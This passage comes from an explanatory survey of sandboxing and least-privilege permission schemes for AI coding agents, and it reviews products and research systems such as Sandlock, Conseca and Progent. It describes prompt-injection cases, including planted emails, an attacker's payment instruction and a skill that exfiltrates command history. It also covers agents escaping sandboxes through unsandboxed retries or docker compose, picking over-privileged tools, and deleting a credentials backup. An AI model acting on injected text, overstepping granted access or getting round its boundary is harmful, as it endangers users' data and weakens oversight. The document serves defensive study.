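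The boundary may also cover less than a user expects. Claude Code's sandbox confines shell commands, but its built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside it and follow separate permission rules, as do the tool servers that users connect to the agent. If a user blocks a directory only in the sandbox settings, `cat` cannot read it but the built-in Read tool still can. To put everything behind one boundary, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside its sandbox runtime or a container.

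### Files that run later

Git can run scripts, called hooks, at certain points, such as before each commit. If a sandboxed command could write a hook, the hook might later run with full access when the user typed `git commit` in an ordinary terminal. The makers of Zed, another code editor with a sandboxed agent, say this is why the agent can't even request write access to `.git`.

Codex also makes the whole `.git` directory read-only, so a command cannot commit from inside the sandbox. Claude Code protects only the hooks and configuration in that directory, so commits still work. It also protects shell start-up files and its own settings, since a command that could edit those might give the next command more access.

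No list of protected files can solve this problem completely, because a coding agent's job is to write code that someone will usually run. If a hijacked agent adds a harmful line to a test or a `Makefile`, the sandbox confines that line when the agent runs it, but not when the developer runs it later. Developers therefore still need to review the agent's changes.

### What the sandboxes break

Some failures resemble those of the older retrofits. On macOS, Claude Code's sandbox breaks Git over SSH and can stop tools written in Go from verifying encrypted connections. The test runner `jest` may hang because a helper program it uses doesn't work inside the sandbox. On Linux, Cursor's sandbox makes each command appear to run as root, so a script that looks up the user ID gets 0. This causes no immediate error, but the script may then give files the wrong owner. Cursor supplies the real user ID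 in an environment variable, but the script's author has to know about it.

A user of Antigravity describes a less obvious failure in *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)*. The sandbox blocked everything listed in the project's `.gitignore` file, which lists what Git should not record. Developers use it to exclude secrets but also installed packages, so the agent could no longer run the project's own copy of Python. The user worked around this by commenting out the contents of `.gitignore` between commits.

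Developers usually run an incompatible tool outside the sandbox, as FreeBSD's did for `tcpdump` with its `-z` option. This is riskier with an agent, which may choose the unsandboxed command after reading hostile text and may have written the file that the command acts on. Anthropic cites `docker compose`, which starts containers described in a project file. An agent that can edit this file and run the command unsandboxed has largely escaped its boundary.

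The agents can also rerun a blocked command with more access, usually after a prompt or an automatic review. Anyone who wants a fixed boundary has to switch this off. Claude Code has a strict setting for this, though commands on the user's exclusion list still run outside the sandbox. OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex in one of its two sandboxed modes.

### The figures on interruptions

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Cursor reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Prompts and stops are different measures, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

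Sandboxes plausibly save users a great deal of time, since a command that can only write to the project needs less supervision. But neither figure measures protection, because a sandbox that allowed everything would also remove every prompt. The figures are better evidence about adoption, since developers of older programs got little in return for adding a sandbox, whereas an agent's users notice the benefit immediately.

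### Sandlock

Sandlock, by Wang and Zheng, tries to make finer decisions than the four products without needing administrator privileges or a container. Before a command starts, Sandlock gives Landlock or an ordinary seccomp filter the rules that don't depend on what the command does as it runs, such as which directories it may write to. A separate supervising process handles the other rules.

The supervisor uses a newer feature of seccomp, which lets a filter suspend a system call and refer it to another process. Suppose a command tries to connect to a server:

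1. The command calls `connect` with a pointer to the server's address, and the kernel suspends the call.
2. The supervisor copies the address out of the command's memory and checks the copy against a list.
3. If the address is on the list, the supervisor obtains a duplicate of the command's socket and makes the connection itself, using its own copy of the address.

This avoids the race that defeated older systems. A second thread can still overwrite the original address, but the kernel never reads it again. Sandlock also looks up each permitted host name once, at the start, so an attacker cannot later point the name to a different machine.

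The program that launches the agent's commands can register a function that the supervisor calls when certain events occur. For example, `npm install` needs the network to download packages, but the tests that follow may not need it, so the function can withdraw network access when the test program starts. The function should not rely on program names to block an attack, since hostile code can rename a tool or do the same work without it.

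Sandlock can also give each stage of a pipeline its own restrictions. In the paper's example, `cat` reads a private file and passes the text to `tr`, which converts it to capitals but cannot open the private directory. This is useful for agents because the danger is greatest when one process has private data, reads untrusted text and can communicate with the outside. A developer can split these abilities across stages, but has to find a split that still gets the work done. Even then, an attacker who takes over the first stage controls what it sends to the next.

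Sandlock can hold a command's file changes until somebody accepts or discards them, but it cannot recall data the command has already sent over the network.

Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock's overhead on a laptop-class processor. Running `echo` took about 6 milliseconds in the sandbox, roughly 5 more than without it, while Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock. At that rate, a hundred short commands would take 0.6 seconds in Sandlock and about 26 in Docker. This comparison favours Sandlock, though, because an agent can start one container and keep it open for a whole session.

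The database Redis handled about 75,200 write requests a second in the sandbox, compared with 75,500 without it. When the supervisor had to handle every message, a short exchange between two programs took 55 microseconds instead of 20. A call to a language model takes at least a tenth of a second, so the extra 35 microseconds would not noticeably slow an agent.

There is less evidence on security. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as reading a file outside the permitted directories, and all ten gave the right result. The checks show that the rules work as intended in simple cases, but nobody was trying to break out of the sandbox. `make`, `node` and the test tool `pytest` ran without modification once they had access to their temporary directories. The researchers left broader compatibility testing for later.

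### Containers and virtual machines

A developer can avoid much of this work by giving the agent a separate environment. A container has its own file system but shares the host's kernel, while a virtual machine has its own file system and kernel. gVisor is between the two, running a container on a substitute kernel that handles its system calls. The agent can install packages and change system files inside any of these, because the environment contains little that belongs to the user.

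Docker's *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety* argues that process sandboxes are the wrong long-term approach because they confine the agent without supplying the environment it needs, so the agent constantly has to access the host. Docker sells the alternative, but the point is fair for some tools. Claude Code's sandbox cannot run `docker`, and giving a command access to the host's Docker service effectively gives it control of the host. Docker's product now gives each agent a small virtual machine with its own Docker service, so the agent can start containers without using the host's.

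OpenAI's *Sandbox security* likewise recommends isolated computers, such as virtual machines, for applications that run model-written code. Wang and Zheng concede that a virtual machine is still the right choice when hostile users share a computer. A command can escape a process sandbox or an ordinary container through a flaw in the host's kernel, but a virtual machine adds another barrier.

Anthropic uses all three approaches. Claude's chat website runs code in temporary gVisor containers, Claude Code uses its process sandbox, and Cowork uses a virtual machine. Anthropic chose the virtual machine for Cowork because office workers can't be expected to judge shell commands, so the boundary has to hold without their help.

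The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the program that communicates with the model outside and kept only code execution inside. It also moved users' local tool servers out, partly because some of them had to work with programs on the host. Companies' security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so administrators had to collect event logs afterwards.

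A separate environment also has to let some things through, so someone still has to decide which files and hosts the task needs. Cowork's virtual machine can reach the folder the user selects, and a hijacked agent can damage anything in it. The network remains the harder problem, since the upload to an attacker's account happened while the virtual machine was working correctly. A guide from the University of Cambridge recommends starting with a short list of allowed hosts and keeping it in the project's repository, so that a colleague reviews each addition.

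### An illustration: repairing a failing test

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a small web service's repository. Fixing it takes ordinary development steps. The agent reads, edits and compiles the code, then runs the test, which starts the service on a local port and sends it a request. The fix turns out to need a newer version of a library, so the agent downloads it. Finally, the agent pushes the change to GitHub.

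| Step | Can a fixed boundary allow it? | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Read and change the source files | Yes, with `.git` hooks and settings protected | Harmful code that someone runs later |
| Compile | Yes, with access to the compiler, system libraries and a temporary directory | Small, if the private files are unreadable |
| Use a local port | Yes, if the test starts its own server | Other services on the machine, if the rule is broad |
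| Download the library | Mostly, by allowing the package registry | Malicious packages, and uploads to the same host |
| Push the change | Only by allowing more than this one push | Private data or bad code sent out with valid credentials |

Build tools often cache downloaded packages and build outputs outside the project, where the sandbox forbids writing. Compiling may therefore require moving these caches, and Cursor has a setting that puts them in a shared temporary directory.

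Access to local ports differs between Linux and macOS. On Linux, each command in Claude Code's sandbox has its own private local network, so a test can reach a server that the same command started but not a database already running on the machine. On macOS, the user can allow local connections, but this opens every local port, including those of services that require no password. These rules are easy to overlook. Cursor's sample configuration for a project that needs a database on the local network contains no rule for the database, although Cursor blocks private addresses by default.

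The agent cannot download the library during a set-up phase, because nobody knew about the new version until the agent found the fault. Instead, the boundary can allow access to the registry for the whole session. This has the benefit that an installation script in the package would run under the same restrictions as the agent's other commands. But anyone with an account can publish packages to the registry, so a hijacked agent could probably use an attacker's token to publish the source code there.

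The push is the hardest to allow in advance. The agent needs to reach GitHub and use the developer's credentials, and to the proxy, a push of the repaired test looks much like a push of the developer's private files. Sandlock can limit web requests by method, host and path, which could restrict pushes to a single repository. This works only if the command accepts Sandlock's certificate, so that Sandlock can read the encrypted request. Even then, the rule wouldn't control what the commit contains. For this task, a sensible fixed boundary would allow everything up to the push and leave the push to the developer, who can read the change first.

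### Testing the boundary

A sandbox that isn't working looks the same as one that is until a command tries something forbidden. Users can test for this by having the agent run a few harmless commands:

```sh
touch ./probe && rm ./probe             # in the workspace: should work
touch ~/sandbox-probe                   # outside it: should fail
sh -c 'sh -c "touch ~/sandbox-probe"'   # from a child's child: should fail
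touch .git/hooks/probe                  # protected path: should fail
curl -m 5 https://example.com           # host not allowed: should fail
```

The first line matters because a sandbox that blocked everything would pass the other four. Wang and Zheng's checks similarly pair most forbidden operations with a permitted one. Running the same lines in an ordinary terminal, where they should all work, also helps. If `curl` fails there too, its failure in the sandbox doesn't show that the sandbox blocked it.

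The third line tests whether the restrictions also apply to programs that a command starts. Anthropic says in *Beyond permission prompts* that Claude Code's restrictions do. A more realistic test puts the forbidden operation in a `Makefile` or a test script, since agents start most programs that way.

Commands that test the sandbox have to run the same way as the agent's own commands. In Claude Code, a command that the user types at the agent's prompt usually runs outside the sandbox, so Anthropic tells users to ask Claude to run the test, and to refuse if Claude offers to retry a failed command without the sandbox. Codex has a separate `codex sandbox` command that runs any program under Codex's sandbox restrictions, and on macOS it can also log what they blocked.

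The agent should also refuse to start if it cannot set up the boundary. By default, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed when a required package is missing, unless users change the `failIfUnavailable` setting to make it exit instead. Since version 24.04, Ubuntu's default security policy has stopped Bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs, so this fallback can happen on an ordinary machine. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that some agents fall back without any message when they run inside a container.

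Older programs could often reasonably continue without full protection, as with Landlock on older kernels. But an agent's user may have switched off the prompts because the sandbox was supposed to replace them. Sandlock therefore will not run on Linux versions older than 6.12.

The tests are worth repeating after an update, because an update can change which connections are allowed. Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever address an allowed host name resolved to, including services on the user's own machine. It now blocks most such connections, which closes a gap but can also stop a project from reaching its own test server through one of those names.

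## Granting an agent access as its task unfolds

Two steps in the repository example, downloading the newer library and pushing the repaired code, fitted a fixed boundary badly because each needed specific access for only a few minutes.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can list an agent's commands in advance, so the access it needs must be predicted from the user's request. In the paper's example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service. The agent needs to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs write access. Wiping its memory and starting again with a new policy would be safe but would discard useful context, while keeping the memory would also keep any hostile text the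 agent has read.

Developers have tried four ways of adjusting an agent's access to the task, and they can combine them.

| Procedure | Who decides | Why it may refuse needed access | Why it may grant needless access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask at each refusal | The user | The user is away or misunderstands the request | The user approves out of habit |
| Derive a policy from the task | A model, sometimes with a person's approval | The task description doesn't mention a step | The model guesses too broadly |
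| Use a broker | Whoever defines the broker's operations | No operation fits the step | An operation does more than the step requires |
| Train the agent's model | The model itself | The model gives up too early | The model picks a powerful tool anyway |

### Asking the user

When a command needs access outside the boundary, the program that launches commands can pause and show the request to the user. The user can approve the extra access once or for the rest of the session, and the command then runs with it. If the user refuses, the model receives the refusal and can try something else. No policy captures the purpose of the task as well as the user understands it, but this approach requires the user to keep paying attention.

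Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite this figure and argue that people tend to approve broad access to get on with their work. The figure is weaker evidence of approval fatigue than it looks, because most prompts probably concern harmless commands that a careful user would also approve, and the 7% that users refused could include every harmful one. Parkinson and colleagues propose a better study, which would plant harmful requests among ordinary ones and count how many people approve them. It would also test whether people decide better when several requests arrive together with an explanation.

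Anthropic's response was an "auto mode", in which models make most of these decisions for the user. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) summarises two tests of it. In Anthropic's own test, the mode failed to stop 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. In a stress test by other researchers, the failure rate was as high as 81%, and 36.8% of the actions were of kinds the mode doesn't check. For example, an agent can sometimes edit a file directly to get the same result as a command that would have needed approval. The two tests used different sets of actions, so neither rate is a good estimate for everyday use.

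### Writing a policy before the work starts

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, describe a prototype, Conseca, in which one model writes a policy and another does the work:

1. The policy model reads the user's request and some context that the developer trusts, such as file names and email addresses. It never sees the contents of emails or files, where an attacker could have placed instructions.
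2. It writes a rule for each tool, along with a reason that a person can check.
3. The agent proposes a command, and ordinary code compares it with the rules.
4. If the rules forbid the command, the agent receives the reason and can propose another.

In one example, a user called Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The resulting policy bars the agent from deleting anything and lets it send mail only from Alice's address, to addresses at her workplace, and with "urgent" in the subject line.

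Tsai and Bagdasarian ran an agent on 20 office tasks on a Linux machine, five times each. On average, it completed 14.0 tasks without restrictions, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none under one that forbade all changes. Conseca reduced the number of completed tasks about as much as the looser fixed policy, but it also stopped the agent from obeying a planted email that asked for messages about security flaws, except when the user had asked it to carry out tasks in urgent emails. The security evidence is thin because it rests on that one email. The agent used Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old model that often got stuck after a refusal, so a current agent would probably lose fewer tasks.

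Conseca's main weakness comes from keeping untrusted text away from the policy model. If a user asks the agent to do whatever the manager requested in an email, the policy model cannot determine what to allow. The failing test presents the same problem, because the request to fix it doesn't mention a library.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured both kinds of error for agents in an invented company. Its 600 tasks come from six departments, and each task is labelled with the permissions it needs from a list of fifteen. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 500 tasks, then used the other 100 to compare it with Claude Haiku 4.5, which saw six examples, and with a simple method based on word frequencies.

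| Method | Tasks with needless access | Tasks missing needed access |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |
| Word frequencies | 33% | 43% |

Noyan had set two conditions for practical use in advance. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack needed access, and the average precision, the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, had to be at least 0.90. No setting of any method met both.

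Noyan reports that the system removed 84.4% of the risk-weighted access that an agent would have if it held all fifteen permissions, while limits based only on the employee's department removed 27.9%. This measure also counts needed permissions that the system wrongly removed, so an agent with no permissions would score 100%. The fifteen permissions carry a total risk weight of 31, and the system left about 4.9 per task, of which only about 0.5 was unneeded. It removed most of the excess access, but it also left 23% of tasks without at least one permission they needed.

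### Changing the policy during the work

An agent can learn what access it needs only by reading, and an attacker may have written some of what it reads. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats changes that reduce access differently from changes that add to it. In its example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The agent then reads the list and finds that it must post a summary of recent messages to the user's Slack account.

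A model then proposes a new policy with three more tools, and Progent asks for approval because the policy has grown. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting messages to that name, which Progent accepts automatically. Later the agent reads an email with a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox. If this fools the model into proposing a tool for sending email, the policy would grow again and need approval.

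Progent does not rely on a model to tell the two kinds of change apart. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that every call allowed by P′ was already allowed by P. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, tests this for every tool and every possible argument. The set of permitted calls can therefore never grow between approvals, whatever the agent reads.

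On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another test, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The researchers set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, as a careless user might, so the benefit came from the model's ability to write good policies, not from a user's approvals. The first policy alone reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

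Only 6% of the policy updates in AgentDojo were expansions, so a user would see few approval requests. That share may be higher in open-ended work, because the researchers had allowed harmless read-only tools from the start and many AgentDojo tasks state their goal clearly. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile tool results may cause Progent's update mechanism to loosen its rules. The solver prevents this from happening unnoticed, but it cannot determine whether the task justifies an expansion. A person or a rule must still decide that, though far less often than if Progent prompted the user at each refusal.

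### Brokers and temporary credentials

An agent can use a broker much as `tcpdump` uses Casper. The agent names an operation and its arguments, and the broker checks them, performs the operation with its own credentials and returns the result. If the operations are narrow, even a hijacked agent can do little with them. But someone has to define them in advance, and an operation as broad as "run any Git command" would remove most of the protection.

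In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) propose a similar arrangement for personal data. A long-lived agent keeps the user's details and creates a disposable agent for each task. A filter passes the disposable agent only the details the task needs, and a firewall checks its traffic with outside services. If a task seems to need more, the agent can ask the user to justify the disclosure. In their example, a flight-booking tool returns a note with an instruction to pay an attacker $500. The disposable agent may follow the instruction, but its payment request still has to pass the firewall.

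A broker can also hand out temporary credentials, which is more flexible than a list of operations. According to Parkinson and colleagues, a common type of GitHub token lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. Summarising one repository's open issues requires only two read-only tools. In their proposal, elastic least privilege, the agent starts with little access and borrows more from a credential issuer. The owner limits how much it can borrow, and the organisation bans certain combinations of access for all agents, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside.

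Borrowed access uses up a budget that refills over time. The cost per minute is

s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …),

where *w* is the power of each permission (1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering), and *h* starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps making requests. The multiplier *s* depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination. It is 1.5 with one of the three ingredients above and 3 with two, while the issuer always refuses the third.

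Suppose an agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. It can already read public issues, which count as untrusted input, so reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds an outside channel, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, or about 14 after the increase for a repeated request. If the agent reads for six minutes, then holds both permissions for six more and returns them, it uses 93 units. Holding both for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240.

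The proposal also covers an attack in which a hostile issue contains instructions for the agent to copy the user's private code into a public repository. The agent gets temporary read access to eight private repositories, for between 11 and 18 minutes each, but the issuer refuses to let it publish anything, even after that access expires, because the agent may still remember what it read. The user sees one request for 22 more repositories instead of 22 separate prompts.

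These numbers come from a small simulation with parameters that the researchers chose for illustration. Parkinson and colleagues' central open question is whether models would respond to the prices. The ceiling does not depend on how the model responds, but it can block legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project. Noyan's results suggest that such refusals could be frequent if a rule is based on the permissions an agent holds instead of the ones it uses. Noyan applied three rules against risky pairs of permissions to each department's full set of permissions, and they blocked 31% of one department's legitimate tasks. Of the 57 tasks blocked across the company, 56 did not use both permissions in the forbidden pair. Elastic least privilege should block less legitimate work, because an agent borrows access only when it expects to need it.

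### Agents that choose more access than they need

The other procedures would be easier to run if agents asked for less access. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this without being told to. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios offers six tools, three with narrow access and three with broad access, and any of the six can do the job. For example, an agent could answer a question about a calendar with a tool that reads the calendar or one that opens the user's whole workspace. The narrow tools sometimes return temporary errors, such as a lost connection. Yang and colleagues counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a broad tool within five turns while it still had an untried narrow one.

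Six of the 11 agents did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GLM-5. Models released since then may behave differently. Errors had a large effect even on the better agents. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Sandboxes also return errors when they refuse something, so they could plausibly push an agent towards broader tools in the same way.

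Training models to refuse harmful requests had mixed results, reducing one model's over-privileged rate from 68.8% to 62.5% but raising another's from 50.4% to 60.7%. This is probably because the user's request in these scenarios is harmless and only the method is excessive.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example with real coding agents and no attacker. The task is to tidy a directory that contains, among other things, two obvious junk files and an old backup of credentials. Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands each deleted a different set of files, and three of the four destroyed the backup. A fixed boundary would not have prevented this, because the agent needed permission to delete files in that directory.

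### Training an agent to use less

Tu and Tu trained a model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,500 tasks involving terminal commands and other tools. For each attempt, the procedure was:

1. A broker scores every action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority: changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting many things at once, and making lasting changes.
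2. After the attempt, the software takes the highest score of each kind and subtracts the amount that the task's author had judged sufficient. Anything left above zero is excess.
3. The model earns a reward for completing the task with evidence and loses some of it for excess authority, blocked actions and forbidden reads.
4. Training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely.

For example, an agent asked only to suggest a fix needs only to read the bug report, not edit the code. After training, the model applies what it has learned without further decisions from the developer.

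Across the model's 2,896 attempts at 500 new tasks, "safe success" rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. The share of attempts that succeeded but used excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%.

| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task safely | 1,864 | 2,852 |
| Completed it with excess authority | 132 | 23 |
| Did not complete it | 900 | 21 |

After training, there were 988 more safe attempts but only 109 fewer with excess authority, so most of the improvement in safe success came from the model getting better at finishing these tasks. The model also became more restrained, with the share of completed attempts that had excess authority falling from 6.6% to 0.8%. It did not achieve this by refusing to act, which is the obvious way for such training to go wrong.

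The results did not transfer well to the 544 scenarios from Yang and colleagues, where the trained model chose over-privileged tools 45.0% of the time, compared with 45.2% before training. With an instruction to prefer narrow access, the rate was 37.9% for the trained model and 41.2% for the untrained one. Tu and Tu then trained the model on 400 more tasks, half of them in the style of those scenarios, and the rate fell to 38.05% without the instruction and 26.65% with it. Yang and colleagues achieved a larger reduction for Qwen3-8B, from 64.9% to 27.0%, by training it on scenarios built like the test scenarios.

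The main figures also come from the best of three training runs. That run reached 97.63% safe success on a smaller set of tasks, while the other two reached about 86%. Tu and Tu recommend keeping permission checks and sandboxes in place alongside this training, which seems right because the method still fails in unfamiliar settings.

### Tests with a known right answer

Most of these tests depend on somebody deciding beforehand how much access is enough. Yang and colleagues had two models and then human reviewers confirm that every narrow tool could do the job, Tu and Tu wrote an allowance for each task, and Noyan used labels. This makes the scoring clear, but an agent at work has no guarantee that a narrow tool will be enough. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, describe the smallest sufficient set of actions as "oracle-defined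 and often not known in advance". If two narrow tools have failed and nobody has promised that a third will work, trying a broader one may be sensible. The 30% figure therefore shows that many models take little care to avoid broad tools, but it is a poor estimate of how often they use excess authority in real projects.

There may also be more than one right set of permissions for a task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Google and Microsoft publish for their online services. On Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's office services, about 30–33% of tasks had several minimal sets of permissions, each allowing different operations, compared with 3.2% of tasks for Google. A benchmark that accepts only one set would count some good choices as errors.

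*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids having to define the minimum by removing one permission at a time from those that a project's instructions request, then running the agent's task again. If the result still passes its tests, the permission was unnecessary for that task. As with *Loupe*'s similar method for system calls, the reliability of the answer depends on the quality of the tests. Removing permissions one at a time can also mislead when two of them are alternatives. The task passes when either is removed alone, so both look unnecessary, but it fails when both are removed. Boundary-Bench, from *Permission Denied* (2026), measures how much an agent's success and costs change under restrictions on its network, files and privileges. This helps with choosing a boundary but doesn't identify which access a particular task needed.

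*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest measurement closer to everyday use. It examined 68,312 published "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that people install to extend an agent, and found that 6,590, nearly 10%, did more than some user requests justified. One skill for tracking hours of focused work also contained instructions for the agent to send the report and the user's command history to an outside account. Even here, the researchers' software generated the requests, so the figure shows how many skills can exceed a request, not how often they do so in practice.

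These test scores are probably more reliable for comparing models or procedures than for predicting error rates on a new project. The calculation for missed behaviour in traced programs cannot predict those rates, because it needs many runs of similar work and an agent may do a particular task only once.

### Misusing access that the task needs

Limiting an agent to exactly the access its task requires still leaves some attacks possible. Shi, He and their co-workers exclude attacks that stay within this access from Progent's scope. For example, if a user asks an agent to choose a product, hostile text on a web page can steer it towards the attacker's product using only tool calls that the policy should allow.

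Policies also restrict some parts of a call and leave others unrestricted. In Progent's example, the agent can post only to the user's own Slack account, but it can post any text, so a hostile email could still put false information into the summary. Similarly, Conseca's sample policy for Alice appears to let the agent send anything to any colleague if the subject line contains "urgent", so a dishonest colleague could receive confidential messages. The policy model could tighten the list of recipients, but it could hardly specify the text of a reply to an email it is not allowed to read.

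The attack on Claude Cowork worked the same way. The agent uploaded files to a permitted server but to the wrong account. Among the 11 real attacks that Christodorescu and colleagues collected, failures to control information flow were more common than violations of least privilege.

Some designs therefore track where data came from. In CaMeL, the agent writes its plan as a program, so a checker can follow data from one step to the next. A rule could keep text from a private file out of an external message, even when the agent is allowed to read the file and send the message. According to the Progent paper, however, CaMeL requires changes inside the agent and makes it less useful. Elastic least privilege uses a cruder version of the same idea and records only whether a session has touched private data.

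### The download and the push

None of these researchers tested the repository example, but their results support using a broker for both steps and asking the developer about only one of them by default.

Before the work starts, the developer can approve a rule that lets the broker download newer versions of libraries the project already uses. The agent supplies a library's name and version number, and the broker downloads the files and puts them where the sandboxed build can read them. The agent's commands never connect to the registry, so they cannot upload anything to it. The broker should take the list of libraries from the last commit the developer reviewed, because the agent can edit the copy in the workspace.

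This rule will sometimes block a download the task needs. If the newer version depends on a library that isn't on the list, the developer has to decide whether to allow one named package, which is easier than judging a request to open the network. The rule may also let in a malicious release of a listed library, so any code in the package still has to run inside the sandbox.

The developer still has to decide about the push, but the broker can make that decision as narrow as possible:

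1. The agent asks to push its work, and the broker creates a commit from the changed files.
2. The broker shows the developer every change, along with the repository and branch. It takes these details from Git, since a hijacked agent could describe its own work misleadingly.
3. The developer approves that commit.
4. The broker obtains a temporary token for that repository, pushes the approved commit to a new branch and discards the token.

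Parkinson and colleagues note that GitHub can already issue tokens that expire after an hour and work only for named repositories. The agent never holds the token. If the agent changes a file after the approval, the new commit has a different identifier, so the broker won't push it.

A new branch keeps the change out of the main code, but pushing it may start automated workflows that build and test the project on GitHub's computers using their own credentials. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 such workflows had more privileges than they needed. The developer therefore has to check any changes to tests and build scripts before approving the push, because that code may run before anyone reviews the branch.
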